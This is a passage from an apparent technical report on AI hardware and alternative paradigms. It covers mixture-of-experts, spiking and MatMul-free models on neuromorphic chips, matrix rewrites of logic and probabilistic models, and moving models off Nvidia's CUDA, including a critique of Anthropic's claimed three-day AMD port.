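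The software sorts the tokens by expert and then computes a dense product for each expert, so the matrix unit doesn't process scattered zeros. But if 128 tokens arrive together, each Mixtral expert receives 32 on average, which cuts the arithmetic intensity to about a quarter of a dense layer's. The operator needs about four times as many simultaneous requests to match the dense layer. Patel and Singh add that all the experts must stay in memory and that routing requires extra communication between chips.

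Tokens also spread unevenly over the experts. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes how training software from MetaX, a Chinese GPU maker, makes temporary copies of popular experts, drops some tokens and pads the shorter batches. The dropping and padding keep the matrix products similar in size. Dropping a token changes what the model computes purely to suit the chip, but developers accept this because the alternative is slower. Mixture-of-experts models have become common among the largest language models, while pruned models have not.

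### Spiking networks and the chips built for them

A unit in a spiking network keeps a running total of its inputs and sends a pulse, or spike, when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and each time step adds 0.4. The total rises to 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.2, so the unit fires and subtracts 1, leaving 0.2. Two steps later the total reaches 1.0 and the unit fires again. In many versions the total also leaks slightly at every step.

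A spike always has the value 1, so the receiving unit adds the connection's weight without multiplying, and it does nothing when no spike arrives. A GPU gains little from this because the spikes fall at irregular positions and its circuits run at a fixed clock rate whether or not there is anything to add. The firing threshold is also nonlinear, so the GPU can't merge time steps as it does with the linear recurrences in Mamba.

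Spiking networks are difficult to train on any chip. Gradient descent depends on how a small change in a unit's input would alter its output, but a spiking unit's output jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else. Researchers therefore replace the true gradient with an artificial one. The simplest method passes the error signal back as though the jump were not there.

Neuromorphic chips are built to save energy when little is happening. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues, 2026) traces the chips' development from IBM's TrueNorth, a 2014 chip with a million neurons that used 63 milliwatts to detect objects in live video. Intel followed with Loihi in 2017 and later Loihi 2. The largest neuromorphic system, Intel's Hala Point, joins 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and has 1.15 billion neurons.

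A Loihi 2 chip contains 120 small cores, each with its own memory for weights and states. The cores send each other only nonzero messages. The design suits recurrent models and can process unstructured sparse weights efficiently.

### Language models without matrix multiplication

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling*, removed matrix multiplication from the forward pass of a language model. They restricted the weights in the dense layers to −1, 0 and 1, so the chip subtracts, ignores or adds each input. For example, inputs of 5, 2 and 7 with weights of 1, 0 and −1 give 5 − 7 = −2.

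Attention was harder to remove, because it multiplies queries by keys and both depend on the text. When the team restricted those to −1, 0 and 1 as well, training failed to converge. They replaced attention with a recurrence:

hₜ = fₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ) ⊙ cₜ

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two lists, cₜ is new information from the current token, and fₜ sets how much of the old state to keep. Because cₜ and fₜ depend only on the token, not on the earlier state, the recurrence is linear, and a GPU can process it in parallel during training.

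The team trained the model and a standard transformer at three sizes, using 15 billion tokens for the smallest pair and 100 billion for the others. The table gives average accuracy on six language tests, on which random guessing would score about 33 per cent.

| Weights | Transformer (%) | MatMul-free model (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 million | 41.1 | 40.3 | 0.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 48.0 | 46.2 | 1.8 |
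| 2.7 billion | 50.7 | 49.9 | 0.8 |

Zhu and colleagues say that the gap narrows as models grow. It did narrow between the two larger sizes, but the smallest pair of models was as close as the largest. Their stronger evidence is that their model's training loss fell faster with added computation than the transformer's. They project that the two loss curves will cross at about 10²³ operations. This comparison is nearly neutral between chips because it counts every operation equally, even though an addition takes fewer resources than a multiplication.

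The projected crossing, at about 10²³ operations, is some 60 times the compute of the largest run. That run trained 2.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, which takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations by the usual rule of six per weight per token. Zhu and colleagues compare 10²³ operations to the training of Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B, but Patel and Singh estimate that those models took 7.2 and 8.4 times as many, respectively.

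The name "MatMul-free" also applies only to running the model. Training calculates weight updates by multiplying a matrix of error signals by a matrix of activations, and neither matrix is limited to −1, 0 and 1. It also keeps the weights at higher precision and rounds them again at each step. A chip that could only add could not train this model, which the team trained on eight Nvidia H100s.

On GPUs, better kernels made training 1.26 times faster and cut memory use from 82 to 32 gigabytes by combining several steps that had each read and written memory. At 13 billion weights, the model needed 4.2 gigabytes to run, compared with 48.5 for the transformer, and was 4.6 times faster. The weights at that size were random, so this comparison measured only speed and memory use.

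Most of the benefit probably comes from the smaller weights rather than from avoiding multiplication, since fetching a number from off-chip memory takes far more energy than multiplying it. A weight with three possible values fits in two bits instead of 16. *PD-Swap* (2025) describes later designs that run such models on small FPGAs using five to seven watts. These designs leave the multipliers mostly unused, but they still spend most of their generation time fetching weights and cached keys and values from memory.

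Zhu and colleagues also built an FPGA version. It drew about 13 watts, nearly all of which the board used even when idle. They projected 62 tokens per second for the 370-million-weight model and 23.8 for the 1.3-billion-weight model, assuming a 64-fold speed-up from wider memory access and more parallel circuits. These projections use timings for layers half as wide as those in the trained models. With the correct widths, the paper's timings give 23.8 tokens per second for the smaller model and about 5.8 for the larger.

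### The port to Loihi 2

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) moved the 370-million-weight model to 24 of Intel's chips, with one layer on each. In a GPU simulation, converting the model to the chip's integer arithmetic did not reduce its accuracy. The table compares this setup with other combinations of model and chip, each processing one 16,000-token text at a time. The Jetson is a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices.

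| Model and chip | Generation (tokens/s) | Generation (mJ/token) | Reading a prompt (tokens/s) | Reading a prompt (mJ/token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatMul-free, Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| MatMul-free, H100 | 13.5 | 9,800 | 84,600 | 0.9 |
| Transformer, H100 | 20.9 | 8,200 | 60,500 | 3.8 |
| Qwen 500M, Jetson | 12.6 | 1,200 | 3,617 | 5.3 |

When generating text, Loihi 2 uses about 1/24 as much energy as the H100 does with the same model. But the H100 was almost idle in this test. It can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, and the model takes up at most 0.74 gigabytes, so the memory would allow about 4,500 tokens per second, over 300 times as many as the team measured. Most of that difference comes from software, probably from the delay in starting many tiny kernels one after another. When the H100 reads a long prompt, it processes thousands of tokens at once and uses a quarter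 as much energy as Loihi 2. A company that serves many users from one GPU can get a similar benefit by combining their requests.

The comparison with the Jetson is fairer, since people do use such devices for one request at a time. Loihi 2 was about three times faster than the Jetson and used a third of the energy. Some of that lead comes from precision, because the Jetson ran its models in 16-bit arithmetic. Qwen is also a much better model, scoring 51.1 per cent on the six tests against 39.6 for the MatMul-free model. Abreu and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's training procedure, which is plausible, as the transformer that Zhu and colleagues trained scored only 41.1.

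The Loihi 2 figures are preliminary and exclude the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back. Including those layers would raise the total from 24 chips to 31. An estimate based on a measurement of one chip was 59 millijoules per generated token, but the 24-chip system used 405. During text generation, only one chip works at a time, and the others draw power while idle.

The port provides no evidence about models as large as the leading ones. Each layer has about 12.6 million weights, so at one layer per chip, Hala Point would hold about 14.5 billion weights. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 80,000 chips. Patel and Singh conclude that neuromorphic computing is not yet ready for production at the scale of leading models.

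### SpikingBrain

SpikingBrain is the largest of these projects. Pan and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, took Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, replaced its attention with a mixture of linear and sliding-window attention, and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens, using hundreds of MetaX GPUs. They estimate that this took under 2 per cent of the computing needed to train from scratch.

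Pan and colleagues then converted the numbers that enter each dense layer into spikes. Without leakage, the number of spikes a unit sends is roughly its total input divided by the threshold, so dividing once and rounding can replace the step-by-step simulation. In the earlier example, five inputs of 0.4 add up to 2.0, which makes two spikes. They set the threshold in proportion to the average size of the inputs. For inputs of 0.1, −0.2, 1.2 and 0.5, the average size is 0.5, and using that as the threshold gives counts of 0, 0, 2 and 1.

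On a GPU, the model computes with these counts as ordinary integers. This is very close to quantization, the rounding that developers already use to compress dense models. Only a neuromorphic chip would expand the counts into sequences of spikes and zeros over time, and it could skip the zeros, which would make up 69 per cent of the total. Pan and colleagues say that GPUs can't fully exploit these zeros. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), which describes a successor, reports an energy reduction of more than 40 times for the first 7-billion-weight model but calls the figure theoretical. The comparison is with 16-bit multiplication, although GPUs also run 8-bit models.

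The best-known result, a speed-up of more than 100 times in reading a prompt of 4 million tokens, comes from the more efficient attention, not from spikes. Pan and colleagues measured it on Nvidia H100s and extrapolated Qwen's time beyond 2 million tokens.

The 7-billion-weight model recovered nearly 90 per cent of Qwen's performance. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 65.8 against Qwen's 74.2. The model was tested before its conversion to spikes, so the loss comes from the new attention and the additional training. A larger mixture-of-experts version, also built from the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, has 76 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active. It scored 73.6 against Qwen's 75.3 in the same test software, though more or better training data might have raised its score above Qwen's.

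### Missing hardware or weaker learning

These methods may be absent from leading models because suitable chips are not available at scale, or because the methods learn less well on any chip.

The evidence suggests that a lack of suitable hardware is holding back pruned networks. They keep their accuracy with 70 per cent of their weights set to zero, and they speed up nearly as much as theory allows on chips that can skip individual weights. MatMul-free models did slightly worse than the transformer at every size tested, even with operations counted equally, but their loss was improving faster. They already run on GPUs, using much less memory, so a lack of special chips doesn't explain why large developers have not adopted them. Uncertainty about quality at scale seems a better explanation.

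The case for spiking networks is weakest. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2024 that the largest spiking model for generating text, SpikeGPT, had only 216 million weights, which they attributed to the difficulty of training with on-or-off signals. SpikingBrain avoided this difficulty by starting from a dense model. If that is the best way to make a large spiking model, then spikes help run networks efficiently, but training them still requires hardware built for dense models.

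A direct test would be to train each method and a well-tuned transformer on the same data at several compute budgets, up to and past 10²³ operations, and plot loss against the number of useful operations instead of time or cost. A method that learns less well will have a higher loss than the transformer at every budget, but one that only lacks suitable hardware will match or beat the transformer's loss, even while it runs more slowly. The transformer should be a quantized mixture-of-experts model, because a new method would have to replace that kind of model.

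GPUs are good enough to test these networks. A MatMul-free model already trains on them, and an H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak needs about 70,000 hours for 10²³ operations, which costs about $175,000 at $2.50 an hour. A pruned network costs more to test. The simplest way to train one on a GPU is to do the full dense calculation and set the unwanted weights to zero, so at 90 per cent zeros the same number of useful operations costs ten times as much. For a spiking network that really unfolds over time, the GPU has to repeat the calculation at every time step. Still, even the $1.75 million for the pruned network is a small sum for a large developer.

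## Logical and probabilistic models run as matrix operations

Lisp machines had processors built to suit symbolic programs. Researchers can instead rewrite programs to suit the chips people already own, a habit that Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg, in Computer Architecture Today, call "MatMul-reduction". It worked for state-space models, which were already neural networks. Logic programs, decision trees and probabilistic models are much further from neural networks, and although researchers have rewritten some of them as matrix operations, the new version can need far more arithmetic than the original.

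### A family tree as a matrix

Suppose Alice is a parent of Bob, and Bob is a parent of Carol. The table P has a 1 wherever the person in the row is a parent of the person in the column:

| | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying P by itself gives a new table. Its entry for Alice and Carol adds up one product for each person who might link them, in the order Alice, Bob, Carol:

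0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

Every other entry is 0, so the new table represents the relation "grandparent of". Each entry is the number of people who link the pair. For other relations, this number can be greater than 1, since two people may have several friends in common. The program therefore sets every positive entry to 1.

Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, generalises this to Datalog, a simple logic programming language. One Datalog rule, for example, is that x is a grandparent of z if x is a parent of some y and y is a parent of z. Domingos observes that any such rule amounts to multiplying tables of 0s and 1s, adding the products, and setting positive results to 1. The tables may have more than two dimensions, in which case they are called tensors. If the tables contain ordinary numbers and the last step uses a different function, the same operation computes a layer of a neural network.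 Domingos proposes a programming language made up entirely of equations of this form and writes out a transformer in about a dozen of them.

A rule can also refer to itself. To find all ancestors, the program starts with a table A equal to P and repeats

A ← H(A + A × P)

until nothing changes, where H sets positive entries to 1. In the example, the first round makes Alice an ancestor of Carol and the second adds nothing.

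### What people have implemented

Domingos reports no experiments and lists a CUDA version among the next steps. In *A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI* (2026), Goessmann, Schütte and colleagues treat logical formulas and probability distributions in a similar way and supply a Python library. In *Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026), Shah and Zadrozny ran the ancestor rule on 1,972 people from the Bible with 1,727 parent-child links. The run produced 33,945 ancestor relationships in 74 rounds and passed their checks for completeness.

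The run took 163 seconds on a machine with an Nvidia H200, which doesn't support Shah and Zadrozny's claim that tensor operations allow "symbolic reasoning at neural network speeds". The 74 matrix products need about 1.1 trillion operations, which the H200's matrix unit could do in about a millisecond. Their printed code uses NumPy, which runs on the CPU, so the experiment may not have used the GPU.

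Even at full speed, nearly all of the arithmetic would be wasted, because only about one entry in 2,250 of P is a 1. An ordinary Datalog program keeps a list of facts and, in each round, extends only those it has just found. It reaches each new ancestor pair at most twice, once through each parent of the descendant, so it needs at most about 64,000 steps, while the dense version needs 570 billion multiplications. In the break-even test, the rewriting lowers *p*, but it also lowers *a* by a factor of almost nine million.

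A CPU could probably take those 64,000 steps in a few milliseconds, so even on this small family tree a perfect GPU program would save little time. On a large tree, it would be much slower than the CPU. With a million people, the table would fill a terabyte at one byte per entry, and each round would take an H200 over half an hour.

Domingos proposes two ways to handle sparse tables. The first leaves them to a database engine and sends only the dense tables to the GPU. The second gives every object a random vector and stores a whole set or relation as a sum built from those vectors. The result is dense but approximate. For a set of N objects and vectors of D numbers, he gives the standard deviation of the error as √(N/D). Keeping it to 0.1 takes 100 numbers per object in the set, while a plain list needs one.

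Shah and Zadrozny tried a version with learned vectors on a database of 14,541 entities. They removed some direct links from the training data and tested whether the program could recover them by combining two other links. It ranked the right answer first in 24 per cent of cases. Some of the misses are understandable, because two links can lead to several entities. Still, the method guesses missing facts and can't replace exact deduction.

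### Decision trees

A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. *A Tensor Compiler for Unified Machine Learning Prediction Serving* (Nakandala, Saur and colleagues, 2020) describes Hummingbird, a compiler that can turn a tree into three matrix products.

For example, a lender's decision tree might first test whether income is below 30. If it is, the tree ends at leaf 1. If not, the tree tests whether age is below 25, and ends at leaf 2 for yes or leaf 3 for no. Suppose an applicant has an income of 40 and is 22 years old.

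1. The first product picks out the number that each question needs, here 40 and 22. Comparing them with 30 and 25 gives (0, 1), or no and yes.
2. The second product uses a table with a 1 where a leaf lies on the "yes" side of a question, −1 where it lies on the "no" side, and 0 where the question is not on the leaf's path. Its rows are (1, −1, −1) and (0, 1, −1), so (0, 1) becomes (0, 1, −1).
3. The program compares this with the number of "yes" answers on the way to each leaf, which is (1, 1, 0). Only the second entry matches, so the applicant is at leaf 2.
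4. The third product looks up the answer stored at that leaf.

This method evaluates every question in the tree for every applicant. A full tree eight questions deep contains 255 questions, though any one applicant needs only eight. Hummingbird uses this method for shallow trees despite the wasted computation. For very deep trees, it moves down one level at a time, using table look-ups instead of matrix products.

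Nakandala and colleagues tested ensembles of 500 trees. On their largest dataset, scikit-learn, a standard library, took 1,696 seconds on six CPU cores to make predictions with one type of ensemble. Hummingbird took 702 seconds on the same cores and 4.8 seconds on a GPU, where Nvidia's hand-written code took slightly longer, at 5.6 seconds. Better software made prediction on the CPU 2.4 times faster, and moving to the GPU made it about 145 times faster again. The GPU was a P100, a 2016 model with no matrix unit, so the gain came from its general circuits and fast memory. A compiler built for neural networks was enough to use them.

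The benefit depends on having a lot of regular computation. Of 2,317 complete prediction programs, many with small or sparse datasets, 27 per cent ran slower on the GPU than with scikit-learn on the CPU. Hummingbird also only makes predictions, so users must first train the trees with another program.

### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit is a network of additions and multiplications that represents a probability distribution. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days. On rainy days people carry umbrellas with probability 0.9 and traffic is heavy with probability 0.8. On dry days the figures are 0.1 and 0.4. If umbrellas and traffic are independent once the weather is known, the chance of both is

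0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.244

To ignore traffic, the program replaces the traffic probabilities with 1 and gets 0.34, the chance of umbrellas whether or not traffic is heavy. Dividing 0.244 by 0.34 gives a 72 per cent chance of heavy traffic on a day with umbrellas. A large circuit computes exact answers in the same way, with one pass through the network for each total.

These circuits ran slowly on GPUs. *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck, 2024) examined one with about 150 million edges (connections). Its addition layers took over 50 times as long as its multiplication layers, though they should have needed only 5.6 times as many memory reads. Most multiplication nodes fed 256 addition nodes, and the program fetched the same values again for each one.

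The PyJuice library groups a circuit's nodes into blocks. It loads each block's inputs once and calculates all the block's sums together, as a matrix product on Tensor Cores. Circuits store probabilities as logarithms because the probabilities get extremely small. For the matrix product, PyJuice converts each block's logarithms to ordinary numbers, scaled by the largest, and then converts the results back.

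The table shows how many seconds PyJuice and Juice.jl, the fastest earlier library in each of these tests, take to train on 60,000 examples using the same RTX 4090 graphics card. The last column estimates how far PyJuice remains below the card's peak of about 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second, counting six operations per edge for each example.

| Type of circuit | Edges | Juice.jl (s) | PyJuice (s) | Speed-up | Remaining gap |
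|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 213 million | 141.7 | 15.4 | 9 | 33 |
| RAT-SPN | 132 million | 375.1 | 13.8 | 27 | 48 |
| HCLT | 633 million | 143.2 | 24.9 | 6 | 18 |
| Hidden Markov model | 130 million | 91.6 | 2.9 | 32 | 10 |

Since the chip was the same, the whole speed-up came from removing a software penalty. The hidden Markov model had been running at about 1/320 of the peak, and better kernels made it 32 times faster. The remaining factor of 10 is an upper limit on the hardware penalty. EiNet, another library, was further behind PyJuice than Juice.jl was. It took 5,654 seconds on the HCLT circuit, 227 times as long as PyJuice.

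Slow software had also made the models look worse than they were. A hidden Markov model predicts each word from a hidden state that changes as the text goes on. Liu and colleagues trained an existing one for longer and reduced its perplexity from 9.78 to 8.81 on a dataset of simple sentences. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word.

Despite their speed, these circuits were not competitive as general language models. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, PyJuice's hidden Markov model had a perplexity of 147 with 2,048 hidden states and 168 with 4,096. By 2019, transformers had perplexities below 20 on the same collection, though with longer contexts. Circuits are more useful alongside a neural network, for instance to make a language model's output obey a constraint.

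PyJuice's speed depends on regular connections. Running time fell substantially when Liu and colleagues removed whole 32-by-32 blocks of edges. But when they pruned more than 90 per cent of individual edges, PyJuice's lead over Juice.jl shrank, for the same reason that unstructured pruning yields disappointing speedups in neural networks. Circuits compiled from logical formulas are even sparser. According to *KLay* (2024), the techniques for probabilistic circuits therefore don't work well on them, and earlier researchers had found CPUs faster than GPUs for evaluating them.

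### Search with backtracking

A satisfiability solver searches for values that make all of a set of logical conditions true. Suppose the conditions are "A or B", "not A or C" and "not A or not C". The solver first tries setting A to true. The second condition then requires C to be true and the third requires it to be false, so the solver goes back and sets A to false. The first condition now requires B to be true, and all three conditions hold.

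The solver has to finish each change before it can determine which conditions to check next. Those conditions are scattered across memory, and each takes only a comparison or two to check. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32 that share each instruction, so if threads in a group explore different branches, the GPU has to run those branches in turn. *REASON* (2026), which covers a mixture of logical and probabilistic reasoning, attributes poor performance on both CPUs and GPUs to the same irregular control flow, low arithmetic intensity and scattered memory access.

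The problem could be written as a tensor with an entry for every combination of values, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰ combinations. Solvers handle many thousands of variables because one contradiction can rule out a huge number of combinations at once, as it ruled out every combination with A true in the example. A dense tensor loses this advantage. Datalog is easier because its rules never require a guess, and its running time grows only as a power of the number of facts.

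### Measurements of neuro-symbolic programs

Neuro-symbolic programs combine a neural network with explicit reasoning. *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured seven of them and found that the symbolic part took between 27 and 92 per cent of the running time. The share was highest in NVSA, an IBM system that solves visual puzzles by recognising the shapes with a neural network and then working out the rule that links them. NVSA's symbolic part did only 19 per cent of the arithmetic, so each operation took, on average, about 50 times as long as in the neural part.

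In NVSA's main neural matrix product, the GPU's arithmetic units were 90 per cent busy. In two typical symbolic kernels they were only 5.9 and 4.5 per cent busy, while memory traffic reached 91 and 78 per cent of the chip's limit. Faster code for the same steps could therefore make these kernels at most 1.1 and 1.3 times faster. Merging steps, as FlashAttention does, might help more. Transfers, mostly from the CPU to the GPU, also took about half the time, and better software could avoid some of them. The hardware penalty is probably well below a factor of 50.

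NVSA's reasoning consists mostly of arithmetic on long vectors, so these figures are weak evidence about backtracking. One of its main operations is circular convolution, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in another and adds up the products in a rotating pattern. For two vectors of 1,000 numbers, that takes a million multiplications on only 2,000 inputs, so each input is used 1,000 times. But to run it on a matrix unit, the software has to expand one vector into a matrix of a million entries, and the chip might use each entry only once.

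A small change to the chip can therefore help a lot. *CogSys* (2025) describes a reconfigurable systolic array that runs both neural and vector-symbolic operations. It reports a 75.9-fold speed-up over a TPU-like array, with 4.8 per cent more chip area. The speed-up over GPUs ranges from 4-fold to 95-fold, though some of that may be due to poor GPU software. The TPU's slowness here is evidently not a physical limit, since the operation allows the same data reuse that makes matrix products efficient.

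*REASON* addresses the harder problem of irregular reasoning, using processing elements arranged in a tree. The design finishes its tasks in 0.8 seconds, occupies 6 square millimetres and draws 2.12 watts. CogSys occupies 4 square millimetres and draws 1.48 watts. Both are research designs for small chips, and neither comes with evidence that the methods would rival leading models if they ran faster.

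### What already runs well

Accelerators already suit block-structured probabilistic circuits, large ensembles of shallow trees, and logical rules whose tables are small or mostly full. Vector-symbolic programs are a borderline case, because GPUs run them tolerably and a modest hardware change would help them a lot. Large sparse collections of facts, circuits compiled from logic, and backtracking solvers gain little from matrix units. They run on CPUs, which every data centre has, so nobody needs a new chip to try them. But CPUs are improving more slowly than accelerators, so these methods fall further behind dense networks with each hardware generation.

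Search can still benefit from accelerators if a neural network accounts for most of the computation. Wan and colleagues class AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as neuro-symbolic because it searches a tree of moves and uses neural networks to evaluate the positions. Each evaluation takes far more arithmetic than a step of the search, so it matters little that the search is poorly suited to the accelerator. A paradigm built mainly on logical steps that need little arithmetic would have no such heavy computation to run on an accelerator.

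## Moving a model off Nvidia's CUDA

Sparse networks and logic programs run badly on accelerators because their arithmetic does not suit the chips. Transformers suit every major company's accelerators, but moving one from Nvidia's chips to a competitor's has often taken months. Most of the work is replacing CUDA. Because the model stays the same and the new chip does much the same arithmetic, these moves are a fairly clean test of how far AI can lower a software barrier.

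### What CUDA consists of

Programmers write CUDA code in C++ with a few additions that mark which functions run on the GPU. Nvidia's compiler, NVCC, turns those functions into an intermediate code called PTX, and Nvidia's driver turns PTX into instructions for a particular chip. The C++ part is fairly easy to move. But specialists who want the highest speed also write PTX instructions by hand, and some of these instructions control circuits that only Nvidia's chips have.

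The libraries are harder to replace. cuBLAS multiplies matrices, cuDNN provides convolutions, attention and other neural-network operators, and NCCL moves data between GPUs so that thousands of them can train one model. Their value comes mostly from tuning. In *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture*, Abraham and Okoli (2026) wrote a straightforward matrix multiplication for Nvidia's T4, an older GPU. It ran at 0.72 trillion operations per second, while cuBLAS reaches about 8 trillion on the same chip. Someone who leaves CUDA and writes correct but simple kernels can therefore expect them to run around 11 times slower than tuned ones.

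CUDA also includes debuggers and profilers. A profiler shows why a kernel is slow, for example because it is waiting for memory or because its threads are waiting for one another. Without a good profiler, an engineer has to tune the kernel by trial and error, and so does a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects programs by itself).

The last barrier is what customers have built on CUDA. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia's real moat was never the chips*, companies have millions of lines of code and many internal procedures that depend on CUDA, and Amazon's own documents named CUDA as a major obstacle to the adoption of its AI chips. Spectral Compute, a London startup, estimates that about 80 per cent of high-performance computing code uses CUDA, according to TechSpot. Engineers' skills also make switching harder, much as typists' memory of the QWERTY layout made it harder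 to change keyboards.

### Portability before coding agents

Frameworks choose the kernels for each chip, so in principle they should hide the differences between chips. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Hooker and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works by running functions from PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX on both GPUs and TPUs. A framework could lose more than 40 per cent of its key functions when moved to other hardware, and some of the functions that still worked were too slow to use.

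One missing function is enough to stop a model from running, so losses of this size are more serious than they look as a percentage. Mince and colleagues concluded that specialised hardware impedes research, but their results are better evidence about the role of software. JAX, which Google develops alongside its TPUs, moved to them far better than PyTorch did. The chip was the same in both cases, but engineers had put more work into making JAX run on it.

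Programming interfaces that several chip makers support, such as OpenCL, have existed for years. But Abraham and Okoli write that code using these interfaces often reaches only 50 to 80 per cent of the speed of code written for one company's chips.

### Translating and recompiling CUDA code

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, has its own platform, called ROCm. AMD closely copied much of CUDA's interface, so a tool called HIPIFY can translate much CUDA code by changing the names in it. For example, the command that reserves memory on the GPU changes from cudaMalloc to hipMalloc.

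Renaming CUDA functions does not fix code that relies on details of Nvidia's chips. GPUs run threads in groups that share each instruction. A group has 32 threads on Nvidia's GPUs and 32 or 64 on AMD's, depending on the chip. To add up one number from each thread, a CUDA programmer typically has every thread add the number held by the thread 16 places along, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. After these five steps, the first thread holds the sum of 32 numbers. In a group of 64, the same steps leave out the other 32 numbers, so a translated program may give the wrong total without reporting an error.

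Avoiding such chip-specific tricks makes code safer to move but can slow it down, by an amount that depends on the chip. When Abraham and Okoli wrote this kind of sum without letting threads read each other's numbers directly, it ran 37.5 per cent slower on the T4 but only 2 per cent slower on an Apple M1.

TechSpot also reports that HIPIFY makes incomplete use of low-level features such as PTX, and that Intel's equivalent, SYCLomatic, converts about 90 per cent of a program and leaves programmers to convert the rest. The remaining tenth probably contains a large share of the hand-tuned kernels, which are the hardest part to convert. ZLUDA, another tool, works on programs that NVCC has already compiled, which can make them slower. Nvidia's licence forbids decompiling the output of its tools to run it on other companies' chips.

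Spectral Compute's SCALE compiler replaces NVCC and compiles the original CUDA code directly for AMD GPUs, without translating it first. Spectral says that SCALE's code is in some cases nearly six times faster than code from HIPIFY. This would mean that software slowed the translated programs by that factor in those cases, but Spectral chose and ran the tests itself. SCALE also doesn't remove the dependence on CUDA's hundreds of specialised libraries, and Spectral was still adding support for them and for PyTorch.

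### Writing kernels for more than one chip

A third route is to write kernels in a language that is not tied to one chip maker, such as Triton, which OpenAI developed. A CUDA programmer describes what a single thread does, while a Triton programmer describes operations on whole blocks of a matrix, such as loading one block from each input, multiplying them, and adding the result to a running total. The compiler assigns the numbers to threads and selects the matrix instructions, and it can do both differently for Nvidia and AMD chips.

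OpenAI now relies on this approach. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) describes how the companies use Triton with ROCm to tune OpenAI's models for AMD's newest GPU, the MI455X. Using Triton sacrifices some speed because its compiler often makes worse choices than a specialist would. Even on Nvidia's B200, FlashAttention-4 was up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version of attention.

TileLang also works with blocks but gives the programmer more control over where each block sits in memory and how the chip overlaps copying with arithmetic. This helps when the compiler's choices are poor, but the details specified for one chip may need changing for another.

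Google's TPUs need a different approach because they are not GPUs. PyTorch normally calls one kernel after another. On a TPU, it can instead record a series of operators and pass them to XLA, Google's compiler, which turns them into a single program. XLA has to recompile whenever the dimensions of the data change, so developers pad inputs to a few fixed lengths. If a 600-token prompt is padded to 1,024 tokens, 41 per cent of the positions are padding. Hand-written CUDA kernels don't run on TPUs. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was working with Meta to make PyTorch run on TPUs with less extra work.

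Startups are also trying to automate the tuning. *With $23M in funding, Luminal is the latest startup* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a compiler that generates many ways of running a network on a given chip, times each one, and keeps the fastest. In 2019, a search of this kind took Barham and Isard an hour for a single convolution, and the result was still much slower than hand-written code.

### Anthropic's three-day port

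The strongest claim that AI can do this work comes from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic told investors for its initial public offering that Claude Mythos Preview got prompt processing for one model working on AMD's MI355X GPU in about three days, and that it wrote or ported almost all the kernels by itself (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*). Such work had previously taken 6 to 12 months. Taken at face value, that is 60 to 120 times faster.

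Prompt processing, which consists mostly of large matrix products, is only the first part of serving a language model. To generate answers, the operator also needs software that manages the KV cache, combines requests from many users and moves data between chips without delay. Anthropic's claim covers only prompt processing for one model, not generation, training, or running the service reliably for months. The earlier figure of 6 to 12 months may have included some of that work, in which case the two figures aren't comparable.

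The claim also doesn't include how fast the ported software ran. Anthropic does not appear to have published the presentation, or any comparison of the ported software with the same model on Nvidia's chips. Without such a comparison, readers cannot tell whether the port was worth using.

A slow port can cancel the saving from a cheaper chip. In the break-even test, *a* is 1 because the model needs the same operations on either chip, so switching saves money only if the new chip does them for less (*p* below 1). Suppose an AMD chip costs 20 per cent less than an Nvidia chip with the same rated speed. If the software uses both equally well, *p* is 0.8, and a company that spends $1 billion a year on computing saves $200 million. If the ported software reaches only 80 per cent of the share of rated speed that CUDA reaches, *p* is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and the company saves nothing. At 50 per cent, the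 bill rises to $1.6 billion. Abraham and Okoli give a range of 50 to 80 per cent for portable interfaces.

Engineers' salaries matter less for a company of that size. If a port occupies 30 engineers for nine months at $500,000 a year each, it costs about $11 million. The delay costs more, because the company forgoes $150 million in savings during nine months without the cheaper chips. A company that spends $10 million a year would save only $2 million a year, so recovering the $11 million would take more than five years. Fast, cheap porting therefore mainly saves time for large developers, but it could make switching worthwhile for small ones that can't use someone else's port.

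### How far to trust the claim

*Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), an article from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, gives similar evidence. It reports that Tom Brown, who leads Anthropic's work on computing, spent a weekend using Claude to get the company's internal serving software running on AMD hardware. This account also comes from Anthropic and may describe part of the same effort as the first.

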